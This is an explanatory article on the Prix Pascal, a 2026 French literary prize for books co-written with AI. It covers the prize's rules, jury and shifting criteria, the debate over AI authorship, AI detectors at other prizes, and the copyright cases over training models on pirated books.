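# The Prix Pascal, a French literary prize for books written with AI

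## What the Prix Pascal is and how it chooses a winner

The Prix Pascal de Littérature IA is a French literary prize for book-length works in French that a person has written with artificial intelligence (*intelligence artificielle*, or IA). Three technology entrepreneurs, Philippe Rodriguez, Albin Serviant and Gilles Mentré, announced it on 21 October 2026, the day after entries opened. They called it the first literary prize for books written with AI. AFP's report, published in The Straits Times as *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’* (2026), attributes that claim to the founders and does not confirm it. Anyone who writes in French can enter, from any country and without a publisher. The winner is to receive money and help with publication.

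AFP noted in the same report that organisers of established prizes are rewriting their rules to exclude AI-generated submissions, meaning text whose sentences a machine wrote. The founders of the Prix Pascal invite such text and ask entrants to declare how they produced it.

The machine is a large language model (LLM), a program that its makers train on very large amounts of text until it can write new text in reply to instructions. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Mistral are examples. A model writes a fragment of a word at a time. It estimates from everything written so far which fragments are likely to come next, picks one, adds it, and repeats the process. The instruction a person gives it is called a prompt, which can be one line or many pages on plot, character and style. For a whole book, a writer may prefer an agent, a language model set up to carry out a long task in many steps. An agent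 might outline the book, draft the chapters one after another, reread the draft for contradictions and revise it, while the person steps in at every stage or hardly at all.

### The autumn prizes

Each year, French publishers bring out several hundred novels from late August onwards, a period called the *rentrée littéraire*, and the big prizes follow between September and November. The most prestigious is the Prix Goncourt, which the ten members of the Académie Goncourt award in early November. The winner receives only ten euros, but the book often sells hundreds of thousands of copies, because the publisher wraps a red band around the cover, booksellers display it by the door, and people who buy only one novel a year choose the Goncourt winner for Christmas.

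The Prix du roman Fnac comes earlier in the season and draws attention to one book among the hundreds competing for it. Fnac, a chain that sells books and electronics, runs it with a jury of 400 of its booksellers and 400 member readers. For the 2026 prize, the jury read more than 250 novels from the beginning of the summer and chose thirty, according to Fnac Darty's *Discover the official shortlist for the 25th Fnac Novel Prize* (2026). The thirty titles came out in early July and the five finalists in late August, and the award is due on 21 September, according to Fnac Darty's *2026 Prix du Roman Fnac* (2026).

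The Prix Pascal does not accept books from traditional publishers, so its jury may receive manuscripts that no editor has seen. Literary prizes usually reward books that a publisher has already chosen, edited and printed, and some make this a formal condition. The Académie française's *Prix et concours 2024* (2024), for example, limited entry to books from a publishing house and excluded typescripts, photocopies and self-published works.

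AI use had already become an issue in the 2026 literary prize season. In September the Académie Goncourt removed a first novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien from its list over suspicions of AI use; he says he used it only for research. All eight books on the Goncourt's second list had gone through Pangram 4, an AI detector that estimates whether a model wrote a text, according to RTL's *De l'IA cachée dans les romans du Goncourt ?* (2026). The eventual winner, Philippe Jaenada, then acknowledged that he had used AI to "play with the reader", according to Euronews' *Le lauréat du prix Goncourt 2026 reconnaît avoir utilisé l'IA* (2026). In RTL's *Si tu veux je t'invente un cliché* (2026), he said this amounted to half a sentence, which ChatGPT had suggested.

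The founders of the Prix Pascal first proposed a Goncourt for AI and were flatly refused, according to Internazionale's *La letteratura ai tempi dell'ia* (2026), an Italian digest of a report in *Le Monde*. The digest places the new prize in the wake of the Orélien case, but the project appears to have been under way before that scandal brought it attention. The organisers' blog has posts from 30 August and 2 and 3 September, the last of them numbered 42, and the Orélien allegations only became a public row in September.

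The prize is named after Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician and philosopher. He invented a mechanical calculator, the Pascaline, at nineteen, and his *Pensées* are a classic of French prose. The organisers quote, on the prize's home page, his remark that the arithmetical machine comes closer to thought than anything animals do, yet shows no sign of having a will. They ask what becomes of a work when one party wills it and another carries it out.

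### What an entrant sends in

An entry consists of a seed, a manuscript and a technical file. The entrant submits all three at the same time, using a separate online form for each.

The seed (*graine*) is a short statement of the book's starting idea, about 4,000 characters or two pages long. It can take any form, and the organisers mention dialogue, poem and screenplay. They also allow "a word, a sentence, a number", so the two-page length may be only a guide. The seed stays confidential unless the book wins, in which case the organisers publish it, with the author's consent, to contribute to the debate about co-writing.

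The manuscript should be in French and about 300,000 characters long, counting spaces. Entrants submit it as a PDF with standard margins, one-and-a-half line spacing and page numbers, and include a title and a back-cover text. They leave the author's name off the manuscript so that the jury judges blind. Entrants don't need literary experience. The organisers accept any "natural or legal person", so companies and associations can enter as well as individuals.

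Unlike ordinary prizes, the Prix Pascal has entrants submit a technical file (*dossier technique*) that names the language model and describes the agents or the prompt. Any large language model is allowed, and the organisers say the declaration is information for the jury and not grounds for elimination. They don't explain on the home page how anyone would check it. A writer who had worked without AI could invent a plausible prompt and enter, and the jury would have little to go on except the entrant's word. The fear at ordinary prizes is the opposite, that writers will hide their use of AI.

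The organisers' home page and manifesto set no minimum or maximum for the model's share of the text. Someone who typed one prompt and submitted the result seems to qualify, as does someone who wrote nine chapters by hand and had a model draft the tenth.

The rules changed within days of the launch. On 21 October the Prix Pascal home page required an unpublished work. By 25 October the organisers were accepting self-published books, including those on Amazon's self-publishing service, and excluding only books from traditional publishers. The answer to the question about self-publishing still begins by saying that the manuscript must be unpublished. Blind judging of self-published books now depends on jurors not searching for the text, because pasting a sentence into a search engine might well reveal the author's name.

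### What the jury is supposed to reward

The Prix Pascal manifesto lists the criteria and puts a condition before them. The book must be useful, sound an alarm, or help in an original way to solve one of the ecological, social or ethical challenges that threaten humanity. The organisers argue that language models have made wordplay and ingenious devices easy to produce, so a device that conveys nothing doesn't amount to a work. They want the reader to come away with a new understanding, a warning or a possible solution.

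This is a strange condition for a literary prize, and many prize-winning novels would struggle to meet it. It suits an essay on drought or a memoir of illness much better than a comedy of manners. Many novels have sounded an alarm, but a juror who applied the condition strictly would have to ask what purpose each manuscript serves.

Books that pass this test are then judged on two criteria. The organisers define creativity as a form, voice or construction that nothing in existing literature led anyone to expect. Skilfully recombining familiar elements is not enough. They consider the highest form of creativity to be undoing a convention of the book itself, such as the fixed order of the pages, the stability of the text from one reading to the next, or the separation between writer and reader, but they don't require this. Entries are PDFs with numbered pages, which limits how far they can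 depart from these conventions. An author could still tell readers to take the chapters in any order, but could submit only a fixed sample of a book that rewrote itself for each reader.

The other criterion is new methods. The author must have produced the book in a way that nobody has used before, and the technical file must describe the method precisely enough for another author to reuse and modify it. The file therefore matters much more than the home page suggests. An entrant who writes only "ChatGPT, several prompts" presumably fails one of the two criteria. The organisers provide for publishing the winner's seed, but the home page doesn't mention publishing the technical file, so it is unclear who would be able to reuse the method.

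On the home page, the organisers describe the jury's job differently than in the manifesto. They say that the five jurors assess the manuscripts' aesthetic, narrative and stylistic quality and choose on the quality of the work alone, and that the prize "is not a technology competition". A beautifully written family memoir that its author produced by ordinary prompting, a chapter at a time, would be a strong candidate under the home page's criteria. Under the manifesto's, it would fail on method, might well fail on form, and would have to show that it is useful. An experimental climate essay with flat prose and an ingenious system of agents would do well under the manifesto's criteria and poorly under the home page's.

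In the manifesto, the organisers try to reconcile the two criteria by arguing that both concern conception. What a machine can execute changes from year to year, they argue, but the author remains answerable for what the author decided. The jury is to judge the form the author chose, the constraint the author set and the order the author imposed on the material. This is workable, and jurors can use it to identify the human contribution, but it leaves no obvious place for the quality of the sentences, except under "voice".

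### The jury, the calendar and the reward

The jury has five members, whom the organisers describe as writers, critics, publishers, philosophers and journalists. It picks ten finalists and then the winner. Its decisions can't be appealed, and the president has the casting vote in a tie, which could happen if two books got two votes each and a third got one.

The prize had no jury when it launched, according to AFP. The organisers promised to name the jurors in early November, but one name came out sooner. Jacques Attali, an economist and prolific essayist who once advised President François Mitterrand, agreed to preside on the condition that the prize does not go to a novel, according to Internazionale. This is the most important change from the first two weeks, because the founders had asked for "an unpublished work of fiction" in their statement to AFP on 21 October. By 25 October they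 were inviting both fiction and non-fiction on their home page and "particularly encouraged" essays, biographies and memoirs, though the page's description for search engines still referred to the best work of fiction.

No source connects the change to Attali's condition, though the timing makes a connection likely. The home page still lists fiction as eligible, so a novelist who relied on it could spend weeks on a manuscript that the president has already ruled out. As reported, the condition covers only novels, so short stories or a play might be exempt. The condition is also hard to reconcile with the organisers' assurance that the jury decides in complete independence and on quality alone.

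Other details conflict as well, some in the organisers' own pages and some in the press. *The Guardian* covered the launch on 21 October. The News International's *AI-written books can now win a literary prize* (2026) relays that account, with figures for length and jury size that don't match the home page.

| Point | Home page, 25 October | Other versions |
|---|---|---|
| Entries open | 20 October | 2 November (manifesto) |
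| Entries close | End of November | 30 November (AFP) |
| Award | Early December | Mid-December (AFP) |
| Length | About 300,000 characters | 10,000 to 50,000 words (The News International) |
| Jury | Five members | Five or six (The News International) |
| Genre | Fiction and non-fiction | Fiction (founders' statement to AFP); no novel to win (Internazionale) |
| Earlier publication | Self-published books accepted | Unpublished only (home page, 21 October) |
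| Prize money | Yes, amount not given | None declared (AFP) |

The competition opened on Tuesday 20 October, according to a report by the Swiss news agency ATS published that Friday in Blick, *Le Prix Pascal, premier concours de littérature par IA, est lancé* (2026). The different date in the manifesto is probably left over from an earlier plan.

The difference in length probably also comes from a change to the rules. On 21 October the organisers gave the required length as "Between 300,000 characters", with no second figure. Perhaps an earlier version also had a lower limit, and someone deleted it but left in "between". Fifty thousand words is roughly 300,000 characters, so the upper end of the range attributed to *The Guardian* agrees with the home page. By 25 October the wording was "of the order of 300,000 characters". A 20,000-word text could arguably have qualified under a range, but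 it looks far too short under the later wording.

The prize's home page describes the reward inconsistently. At the top, the organisers offer a sum of money (*une dotation*) and publication of the manuscript. Lower down, they say only that the prize will work to get the manuscript published. In the list of questions at the bottom, they promise publication and media exposure but don't mention money. Internazionale reported at the end of October that the organisers promised to find a publisher, which suggests that they didn't have one yet. Entrants would be safer assuming only that the organisers will try to get the winning manuscript published.

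### How much reading this involves

A French word takes up about six characters, including the space after it, so 300,000 characters come to about 50,000 words, the length of a short novel or a medium-sized essay. The organisers count 2,000 characters to a page, which makes 150 pages. The seed, at 4,000 characters, is 1.3 per cent as long.

The seed contains only the starting idea, so 1.3 per cent doesn't measure the human share of the work. Only the technical file could show whether the author went on to write hundreds of further prompts, throw away most of what came back and rewrite the rest.

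At 250 words a minute, a juror needs 200 minutes to read one manuscript and a little over 33 hours to read ten. Spread over two weeks, that is less than two and a half hours a day, which someone with a job could manage. If the ceremony falls in the first week of December, it rises to nearly five hours a day, which would be hard to fit around a job.

Choosing the ten finalists is the hardest step, because the jury does it at the end of November, just as entries close. If 100 people enter, a juror who wanted to read everything would face five million words, or about 333 hours. That means about eight hours a day, every day from 20 October to 30 November, assuming that the manuscripts arrive at a steady rate, but people tend to enter competitions on the last day. The jurors could divide the pile, at 20 manuscripts and about 67 hours each, but then most books would depend on a single reader's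 judgement. They could also read the seeds and opening pages and continue only with the promising entries, much as publishers do with unsolicited manuscripts. This may be the only practical course, but it would favour books with a striking premise and a good first chapter, and a language model can help with both.

The Prix Pascal has five jurors, and its schedule as written leaves them no time to read the entries. By comparison, the Prix du roman Fnac had 800 readers, who had most of a summer to read about 250 novels, all of which had publishers.

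### "Machine-made" or "co-written"

People who describe the prize disagree about what it rewards. Katie Dancey-Downs, in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines* (published in the British magazine *Prospect* on 5 November 2026), calls the entries "machine-made novels". She says the prize will go to a work of fiction that a language model wrote, and that the prompts the entrant submits will prove that a machine wrote it. The organisers describe the entries as works "co-written with an AI", in which an author and a machine collaborate.

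Part of her description was out of date by the time it appeared. The organisers had opened the competition to non-fiction by 25 October, and if Attali's condition holds, no novel can win. But she was right about the original announcement, and the founders had given the press good reason to think the prize was for novels.

On the main point, each side describes one kind of entry as if it were the only kind. "Machine-made" is a fair name for a book that someone produced by giving ChatGPT a single prompt and submitting the output. The organisers would presumably answer that such a book has no chance, since they state in the manifesto that a machine's ability to write a text proves nothing and that the prize doesn't reward it. But they haven't barred such books. "Co-written" implies that two contributors each did a substantial part of the work, but the organisers set no minimum for either. The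 word therefore covers both an author who plans every scene and rewrites every page and one who does neither.

"AI-assisted" usually describes a book that a person wrote while using a model for research, advice or correction. Jaenada's half-sentence goes slightly beyond that because ChatGPT wrote the words, though nobody would call his book co-written. The Prix Pascal's organisers have not said how much text a model must write for a book to count as co-written.

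The technical file should help a juror judge how much of a book was machine-made, but it can't do what Dancey-Downs expects of it. A list of prompts shows what a person asked for, but not which sentences of the final manuscript came from the model and which the author wrote or rewrote afterwards. A juror would need the drafts for that, and the organisers don't ask for them on the home page.

### The first edition so far

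Internazionale reported that the organisers had received a great many manuscripts by the end of October, but gave no figure. The competition had been open for less than two weeks by then, so some of these books were probably finished or nearly finished before it began. That may be why the organisers decided so quickly to accept self-published work, though they have given no reason.

By the organisers' timetable, entries should have closed on 30 November, the ten finalists should have been chosen, and the ceremony should be imminent or over. As of 6 December 2026, there appears to be no public information about the number of entries, the finalists, a winner or any juror except Attali. The names of the jury are about a month late, but the award is not late yet if the organisers are keeping to the mid-December date they gave AFP.

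## The organisers' case for judging AI co-writing openly

On the Prix Pascal home page, the organisers state that AI is already in writing workshops, manuscripts and bookshops, "often in silence", and that they are using the prize to raise the question aloud. The rest of their argument is implicit. Writers who expect a ban or a scandal have good reason to hide what a model contributed, and a jury that forbids AI learns only about the use it detects. Entrants who lose nothing by naming the model have much less reason to lie.

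The best evidence that writers already use AI in their manuscripts comes from the Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award, a Japanese short-story prize that accepts work written with AI. Its organisers counted 491 of the 2,107 entries for 2026 (23 per cent) as partly AI-created, according to Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature*, a running list of such cases. Yu co-founded Sudowrite, which sells an AI writing tool to novelists.

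The evidence that writers use AI without disclosing it is weaker, because much of it comes from AI detectors. In late October *El País* reported that the detector Pangram had rated *Donde el agua trabaja*, a prize-winning novel by the Peruvian writer David Silva Rojas, 99 per cent AI-generated (Tipismana Urbano, 2026, *The Part About the Machines*). Pangram also flagged three winning stories from the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, but Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, calls such tools unreliable.

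An open prize would probably not do much about concealment elsewhere. A novelist who hides AI use to win the Goncourt wants the sales and standing that the prize brings, and a new prize with an unspecified sum of money is a poor substitute. Chess is a similar case. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players consulted computers, and tournaments for teams of people and machines followed. Ordinary tournaments kept their ban, and arbiters have still had to catch players consulting phones in the toilets. The organisers have a good argument for running a separate competition, but it gives other juries little reason to drop their own rules. Dancey-Downs objects even to the separate competition, saying it sends the wrong message while publishers are cutting ties with authors over AI.

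### What the author contributes

The organisers accept in the Prix Pascal manifesto that anyone can now get a machine to write a text. They argue that this ability "proves nothing", so they reward what an author achieves beyond it. They want works that a person could hardly have produced alone. A juror would struggle to recognise such a work, because a person could in principle have written any 150 pages of French. The most likely candidates are books that would take one person an unreasonable amount of labour, such as an account of a flood told by 400 villagers whose stories all agree on who was where.

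In the organisers' view, the author contributes the conception and, as they add elsewhere in the manifesto, direction, choice and rejection. They open with a line from Pascal's *Pensées* saying that the same words, arranged differently, have a different meaning.

The organisers have a precedent in French literature that they don't mention there. The members of the Oulipo, a group of writers and mathematicians that dates from 1960, compose under rules they set themselves, and one of them, Georges Perec, wrote the novel *La Disparition* (1969) without the letter e. Readers admire both the rule and Perec's skill in keeping to it for some 300 pages. If a model keeps to the rule instead, readers can admire only the idea of leaving out a letter, which takes a minute to think of. The organisers partly concede this when they call ingenious devices easy to come up with. A book written with AI therefore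 has to depend far more on its conception than Perec's did.

Tom Lebrun, a researcher interviewed by Université Laval's ULaval nouvelles (2023) in Quebec, defends a similar position. Lebrun proposes that authorship should depend on intention, meaning the stance a writer takes towards a generated text, and compares this to photography. The comparison partly supports the organisers' case, since photographers don't draw their pictures but are now accepted as their makers. But a photographer who presses the shutter twice gets nearly the same picture, while sending a model the same prompt twice can produce two quite different chapters, because the prompt leaves thousands of choices to the model.

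Authors can regain some of that control through selection, and more of it if they choose between shorter passages. An author who generates twenty versions of each paragraph makes about 600 choices in a manuscript of this length, assuming 500 characters to a paragraph, while one who generates twenty complete books and keeps the best makes only one. En Shijima, who won one of the Hoshi award's prizes in 2026, described working with AI as closer to "choosing" than "writing", according to Yu.

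Models can also supply conceptions, which is a harder problem for the organisers. An entrant can ask for thirty unusual ways to structure a book about drought and pick one. The entrant is responsible for that decision, but choosing a structure is a much smaller achievement than thinking of it. The organisers treat execution as the part that machines keep getting better at, but they give no reason to expect that machines will remain unable to handle conception.

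Conception is hard to judge under these rules because jurors have only the entrant's word for what is in the technical file. An entrant could invent an elaborate method after finishing the book, or have a model write the file. Anonymity is a lesser obstacle, since jurors can read the file without knowing who wrote it. A jury would need the kind of account that Rino Takinouchi, another 2026 Hoshi winner, gave of the story *Erinnerung*. ChatGPT produced the initial material, and Takinouchi corrected confused pronouns, dated phrases and broken logic, changed the title and ending, and added the passages on gene editing. Even this account is self-reported. The Prix Pascal jury could choose its ten finalists blind and then interview them, asking each to rework a page using the method in the file. At half an hour each, the interviews would take five hours. The organisers mention no such step on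 the home page or in the manifesto.

The artist Grégory Chatonsky takes co-written books seriously without looking for the human in them. In *Peut-on lire un roman co-écrit avec une IA ?*, he argues that readers begin every book with an unspoken contract, assuming that a person wrote it and that one mind is communicating with another. They therefore interpret the same text completely differently depending on whether they attribute it to a human. For Chatonsky, a literary experience begins when readers consider that writing might be autonomous, and the interest lies in giving up the search for an author's intentions. Lebrun and the organisers take nearly the opposite position, defending co-written books by finding an author whose intentions the reader can still look for.

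### Useful to humanity

The founders told AFP that "only the work itself matters", according to The Straits Times, but the book must also warn, be useful or help with a threat to humanity. A prize can require a subject and still judge literary quality. The Orwell Prize for Political Fiction is open only to fiction on political themes, and its judges then look for the best book. The Prix Pascal could work the same way if usefulness decided only which books were eligible. The organisers would then need to make only a small correction and stop saying that quality alone decides.

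But usefulness seems to be more than a subject requirement for the organisers. The Prix Pascal manifesto points out that AI can now solve mathematical problems that had defeated everyone, then continues, "We ask it here to produce a text" that moves humanity towards wisdom and the preservation of itself and its environment. That sentence gives the task to the AI, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the prize is for what an author conceives. The comparison with mathematics is also weak, because others can check a proof, whereas a book's effect on humanity may take decades to appear and may be impossible to trace.

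The jury is poorly equipped for a quicker test. The organisers' list of professions for the jury includes no scientists, yet they particularly encourage non-fiction. Language models sometimes invent facts and references in fluent prose. Five literary readers might well admire a persuasive essay on water shortages even if it contained a proposal that any hydrologist would reject. A novel with a vague warning carries less of this risk, but the jury's president has reportedly ruled novels out.

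### Practice and public support

The manifesto's second aim is to get people who love literature to use these tools, since the organisers argue that nobody can know them without using them. A small example comes from the 2022 Hoshi award, for which Kamome Ashizawa made 101 stories with AI in three weeks. One of them won a prize. Yu notes that Ashizawa had written most of the winning story, while the other hundred were mostly machine-generated. One writer's results with 2022 models are weak evidence of what a writer could do now, but they do support the organisers' point about practice, since there would be no comparison if Ashizawa hadn't tried both ways.

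The organisers' third aim is to extend France's "cultural exception" to books co-written with AI. They describe France as one of the few countries with both a first-rank literary tradition and companies that build their own AI models. The cultural exception, which France defended in the world trade talks of the early 1990s, holds that a work of art is not an ordinary product and should not be left to the market alone. The organisers credit it with the fixed book price and public funding for the arts. A 1981 law lets publishers set a book's price and limits shops' discounts to five per cent, so that supermarkets can't undercut small bookshops on bestsellers.

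The organisers don't spell out what the extension would involve. Publishers would presumably price co-written books like any others, so the extension would matter mainly for grants. France adopted these protections so that works that are slow and expensive to make could survive beside cheap ones, and opponents can argue that a book a model drafts in an afternoon is more like the competition than the works that need protecting. A fund that pays writers for their time would also have to decide what to pay someone who can make 101 stories in three weeks. The organisers could answer that only the most formulaic AI books will succeed in the market, and that experimental ones will need support as much as experimental poetry does. That is a reasonable argument for funding a few projects, but it doesn't go far towards justifying the same treatment for all AI books. It also depends on who owns such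 books, which the organisers acknowledge French law has not yet settled.

### People whom written language has kept out

The manifesto's most appealing argument is about inclusion. The organisers observe that writing a book takes a command of written language, which people acquire unequally, depending on their schooling, their free time and the language they speak at home. A language disorder, an illness or a disability can also keep someone from writing for years without diminishing what they have to tell. The organisers argue that imagination isn't unequal in the same way. Writers who use a language model must still work on form, but they do so by conceiving and directing the text and by choosing what to keep and what to reject.

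Much of this is right, and writers had ways to get such help before language models. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor whom a stroke had left almost completely paralysed, composed *Le Scaphandre et le Papillon* (1997) by blinking his left eyelid as an assistant read out the alphabet, so every word was his. Dictation and spelling correction also help many writers with dyslexia to write in their own words, and a model that corrects a draft extends that help. The inclusion argument is strongest for books that use AI in this way. It is weaker for a book whose sentences a model produced, because the reader can't tell how the person with the story would have told it.

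Directing a model also takes skills that the organisers don't mention. The author has to explain what is wrong with a chapter and read draft after draft to know which to reject. For someone who finds reading slow and painful, reading several versions of 150 pages may be harder than dictating them once, though software that reads aloud would help.

Disabled writers have objected to this argument before. In September 2024 NaNoWriMo, an American non-profit that ran a yearly challenge to write 50,000 words in November, declared that condemning AI outright had classist and ableist undertones. Many disabled writers replied that they had always written without it, and that it was insulting to imply they couldn't. Some also resented being used to defend technology companies that had trained models on authors' books without permission. The novelist Daniel José Older left the organisation's writers'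 board. The Prix Pascal's organisers are more careful. They accuse nobody of prejudice and say only that some people would gain. But they too speak on behalf of disabled people. Their argument is plausible, but they quote no disabled people in the manifesto, and cite no study of writers with dyslexia, or of people writing in a second language, who have used AI to finish a book.

The prize's rules do little for these writers. To meet the manifesto's criteria, an entrant must know enough literature to judge that a form has no precedent, and enough about language models to document a new method that others can reuse. Those requirements favour people with long educations and technical jobs. The schedule favours them too. A person starting from nothing on 20 October would have had to produce about 1,200 words a day to finish by the end of November, and the organisers count lack of time among the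 barriers.

Second-language writers have one good reason to welcome a prize like this. Kejera argues that detectors are unreliable and biased against speakers of "non-standard" English, and Jamir Nazir, who wrote the most disputed Commonwealth story, was the Caribbean winner. If detectors for French have the same bias, writers whose French is unusual are more likely to be falsely accused at any prize that bans AI. At the Prix Pascal, an accusation of AI use would be meaningless. But writers who use no AI gain nothing from that and still need the other prizes to judge fairly.

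### A yearly measurement

In the Prix Pascal manifesto, the organisers write that nobody knows what state AI literature is in, because people argue from a few examples that suit their conclusions. They propose an annual prize, judged each year on the same criteria by readers from the same profession, so that observations can be compared. After several editions, these should show what the texts have become, how fast they changed and how much of them comes from the machine.

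The organisers were still anonymous when Archimag published *C'était ça ou écrire avec l'IA* on 19 October 2026. They have already changed the rules on length and genre once, within a week of that article. The jurors, who come from at least five professions, will presumably change from year to year as well.

Even if the organisers fix all this, each year will still produce only one winner, whose quality depends on how many people enter. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 entries will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. So if the prize became better known and drew more entries, AI literature would seem to be improving even if the typical book were no better. A better winner in 2027 could also be due to newer models, more practised entrants or a jury with different tastes.

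It is even harder to measure how much of the writing AI did. The Hoshi award's organisers counted *Genome Tower*, the 2026 grand prize winner, as AI-assisted, although the author's disclosed use of AI was apparently limited to the name of a fictional disease, according to Yu. They counted *Erinnerung*, which began as ChatGPT's prose, the same way. Because the total of 491 entries mixes such cases, it doesn't show how much of the writing came from AI.

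Still, the Hoshi figures show how many writers use AI when they are free not to, which the Prix Pascal can't show because every entrant is supposed to use it. The organisers could get much closer to a measurement by publishing anonymised technical files for all the entries. They could also have each jury score a few unlabelled manuscripts from earlier years, along with a few by people who used no AI. Including manuscripts written without AI would help with the problem Chatonsky raises, since jurors who know a machine worked on every text may read them all differently.

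### The founders and their interests

Philippe Rodriguez has the clearest business interest in technology. In 2013 he co-founded Avolta, a Paris investment bank for technology companies, where he leads mergers and fundraising, according to The Big Whale's *Philippe Rodriguez*. The profile lists his specialities as sustainability, gaming and Web3 (internet services built on blockchains). He was president of the association Bitcoin France and is co-president of Metacircle, a think tank on the metaverse, according to Paris Blockchain Week's *Philippe Rodriguez*. He has also written books on blockchain and the metaverse. The most recent book listed in his publisher's biography, Dunod's *Philippe Rodriguez*, is *Comment la technologie peut sauver la planète* ("How technology can save the planet"). The demand that an AI book should help to preserve humanity and its environment fits that outlook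 closely.

Albin Serviant is a serial entrepreneur and investor who has worked with Avolta, according to Paris Fintech Forum's *Serviant albin*, an older speaker biography. He ran the flat-share site EasyRoommate and invested in Daphni, a venture capital fund. Gilles Mentré, a philosopher and former adviser to a French president, took his doctorate in 2025 and studies direct democracy, according to Ash Center's *Gilles Mentre*, his page at Harvard. His company, Electis, makes an internet voting platform that uses the Tezos blockchain and has had support from the French state, according to Nomadic Labs, a company that develops Tezos.

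None of these biographies mentions a stake in a company that makes language models, and the prize accepts every model on equal terms. The founders' financial interest appears to be indirect. A bank that earns fees when technology companies raise money or are sold does better when investors are enthusiastic about technology, and a respected prize for AI books would add a little to that enthusiasm. A venture fund is also likely to own shares in some AI companies by now. This doesn't make the manifesto's arguments wrong, and people who know the industry are natural founders for such a prize. But the organisers require entrants to declare which model they used, while the manifesto doesn't disclose whether the organisers themselves have AI investments.

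## The case that literary prizes should go only to human writers

In her *Prospect* article, Dancey-Downs describes a literary world at war, with writers and publishers devoted to a human craft on one side and people whose machines can produce a novel in seconds on the other. She thinks the Prix Pascal honours the wrong side. Even the prompts that entrants submit count against them, because they will prove that a machine did the writing. She calls the prize a "dispiriting provocation" because it opened while writers were organising against machine-made novels and several authors were accused of passing off AI prose as their own. She also objects to the models themselves, because AI companies trained them on what she calls stolen work.

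Someone could accept one of these objections and reject the rest. A novelist might regard prompting as a respectable craft and still be angry that nobody paid for the books in the training data. Even if the AI companies had paid every author, Dancey-Downs could still say that a person who prompts a model hasn't written a novel. Writers' organisations also worry about their members' income, a concern that can be tested with surveys and sales figures.

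### What a prize honours

Dancey-Downs says in her title that literary prizes are for writers, but spends little time defending the principle. A good defence is that a reader who admires a page of a prize-winning novel usually admires the person who found those words and threw out worse ones. If a model found them, the reader is admiring someone who did different work. Similarly, the organisers of the 1980 Boston Marathon took the women's title away from Rosie Ruiz because she had joined the race about a mile from the finish. Her time was excellent, but a marathon time matters only as evidence that somebody ran 42 kilometres. On this view, a novel is also partly evidence of the work behind it, and the jury honours that work.

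In *« C’était ça ou mourir »*, the lawyer Wery (2026) gives a related explanation for the row over Orélien's novel. He thinks the possibility that AI helped with it troubles people because it raises questions about themselves, art and emotion.

Existing prizes are not purely a way to honour writers. Ursula K. Le Guin wrote in The Paris Review that an award has real value as an honour, but that companies had compromised prizes by using them as marketing. The Conversation's *Book prizes because even a scribbling asshole's gotta eat* gives prizes the more modest purpose of getting money to "actual writers writing actual books". The Bookseller's *The trouble with sponsorship* describes prizes as useful because they single out a few titles from an unmanageable number. Overland's *And the winner isn't* (2019) is more critical, arguing that established authors and large publishers win most prizes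 and that prizes do little for new voices or literary innovation.

A prize meant to honour writers or support them financially should go to a person who wrote the book. But if a prize is meant to help readers choose, a jury could recommend a book co-written with AI, as long as it is worth reading. *Overland*'s complaint counts slightly in favour of the Prix Pascal, because people can enter without a publisher and the organisers ask for something new.

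The organisers answer that they reward conception and leave execution to the machine. They also write in the Prix Pascal manifesto that they don't claim to settle whether the machine will surpass the writer. Neither point would satisfy someone who thinks that finding the words is the achievement. That person has a reason to keep AI out of the Goncourt, but much less reason to stop other people from holding a separate competition. Runners can likewise object to bicycles in a marathon without objecting to bicycle races.

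Writers who work with machines have had a competition of their own for some years. In 2022 the Electronic Literature Organization gave its Robert Coover Award for digital works to *ReRites*, twelve books of poetry that David Jhave Johnston selected and edited from a neural network's output, according to Yu. Entrants had reason to expect that they might lose to a computer-assisted work. A Slovak case is much closer to what Dancey-Downs fears. Zuzana Husárová and Ľubomír Panák trained an early language model on 2,108 Slovak works and lightly edited its poems. In 2021 the resulting collection won an annual prize for the best original Slovak poetry book, beating poets who had written every line themselves.

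The founders of the Prix Pascal first proposed a Goncourt for AI, hoping to borrow the standing of a prize that people trust because humans write the books. Their position would be stronger if they had wanted only a separate competition. Philippe Claudel, the president of the Académie Goncourt, refused the proposal and wants to change the academy's rules to exclude AI, according to Internazionale. His is the clearest reaction from the French literary establishment so far.

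The requirement to submit prompts supports Dancey-Downs's argument less than she suggests. Elsewhere in the article, she complains about the deceit of passing off machine writing as human. Entrants who name their model and hand over their prompts are open about using AI, and it seems unfair to hold this openness against them.

### How books got into the models

Her argument about consent is much stronger. A company needs trillions of words to train a large model, and books are especially valuable because they contain long stretches of edited prose. In 2020 a programmer, Shawn Presser, put Books3 online, a collection containing the text of nearly 200,000 books from a pirate site. Meta and Bloomberg both trained models on it, as Alex Reisner reported in a 2023 *Atlantic* investigation that Dancey-Downs cites. Companies also used larger pirate libraries. American court filings revealed that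 Meta's staff had downloaded from one of these, Library Genesis, which offers millions of books.

The best-documented case is that of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, because three authors sued the company and obtained its records. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Later it bought millions of printed books, many second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. In June 2025 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, ruled that training on the books was fair use, an American exception that allows some copying without permission. He also accepted the scanning of books the company had bought, but not its permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic faced a trial over that library that could have cost far more than it could easily pay.

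The company settled that September for $1.5 billion. Anthropic agreed to the sum and no court imposed it, although Begeek's *Anthropic* (2026) calls it a fine. The settlement covers about 480,000 books at roughly $3,000 each, before lawyers' fees and any share for the publisher. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. In return, the authors gave up their claims over past copying of those books, but they kept the right to sue over anything the models write and granted no licence for future training.

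Only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time could qualify. American publishers routinely register their books and French publishers mostly don't, so a French novelist whose book was in the same pirate library would usually get nothing.

Writers won a lot of money over piracy but very little say in whether their books are used for training. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company can buy a used novel for five dollars, scan it and train on it without asking anyone. The author gets no royalty from the sale because the book is second-hand. Begeek suggests that the company in the case may have emerged stronger, which seems right as far as the legal principle is concerned.

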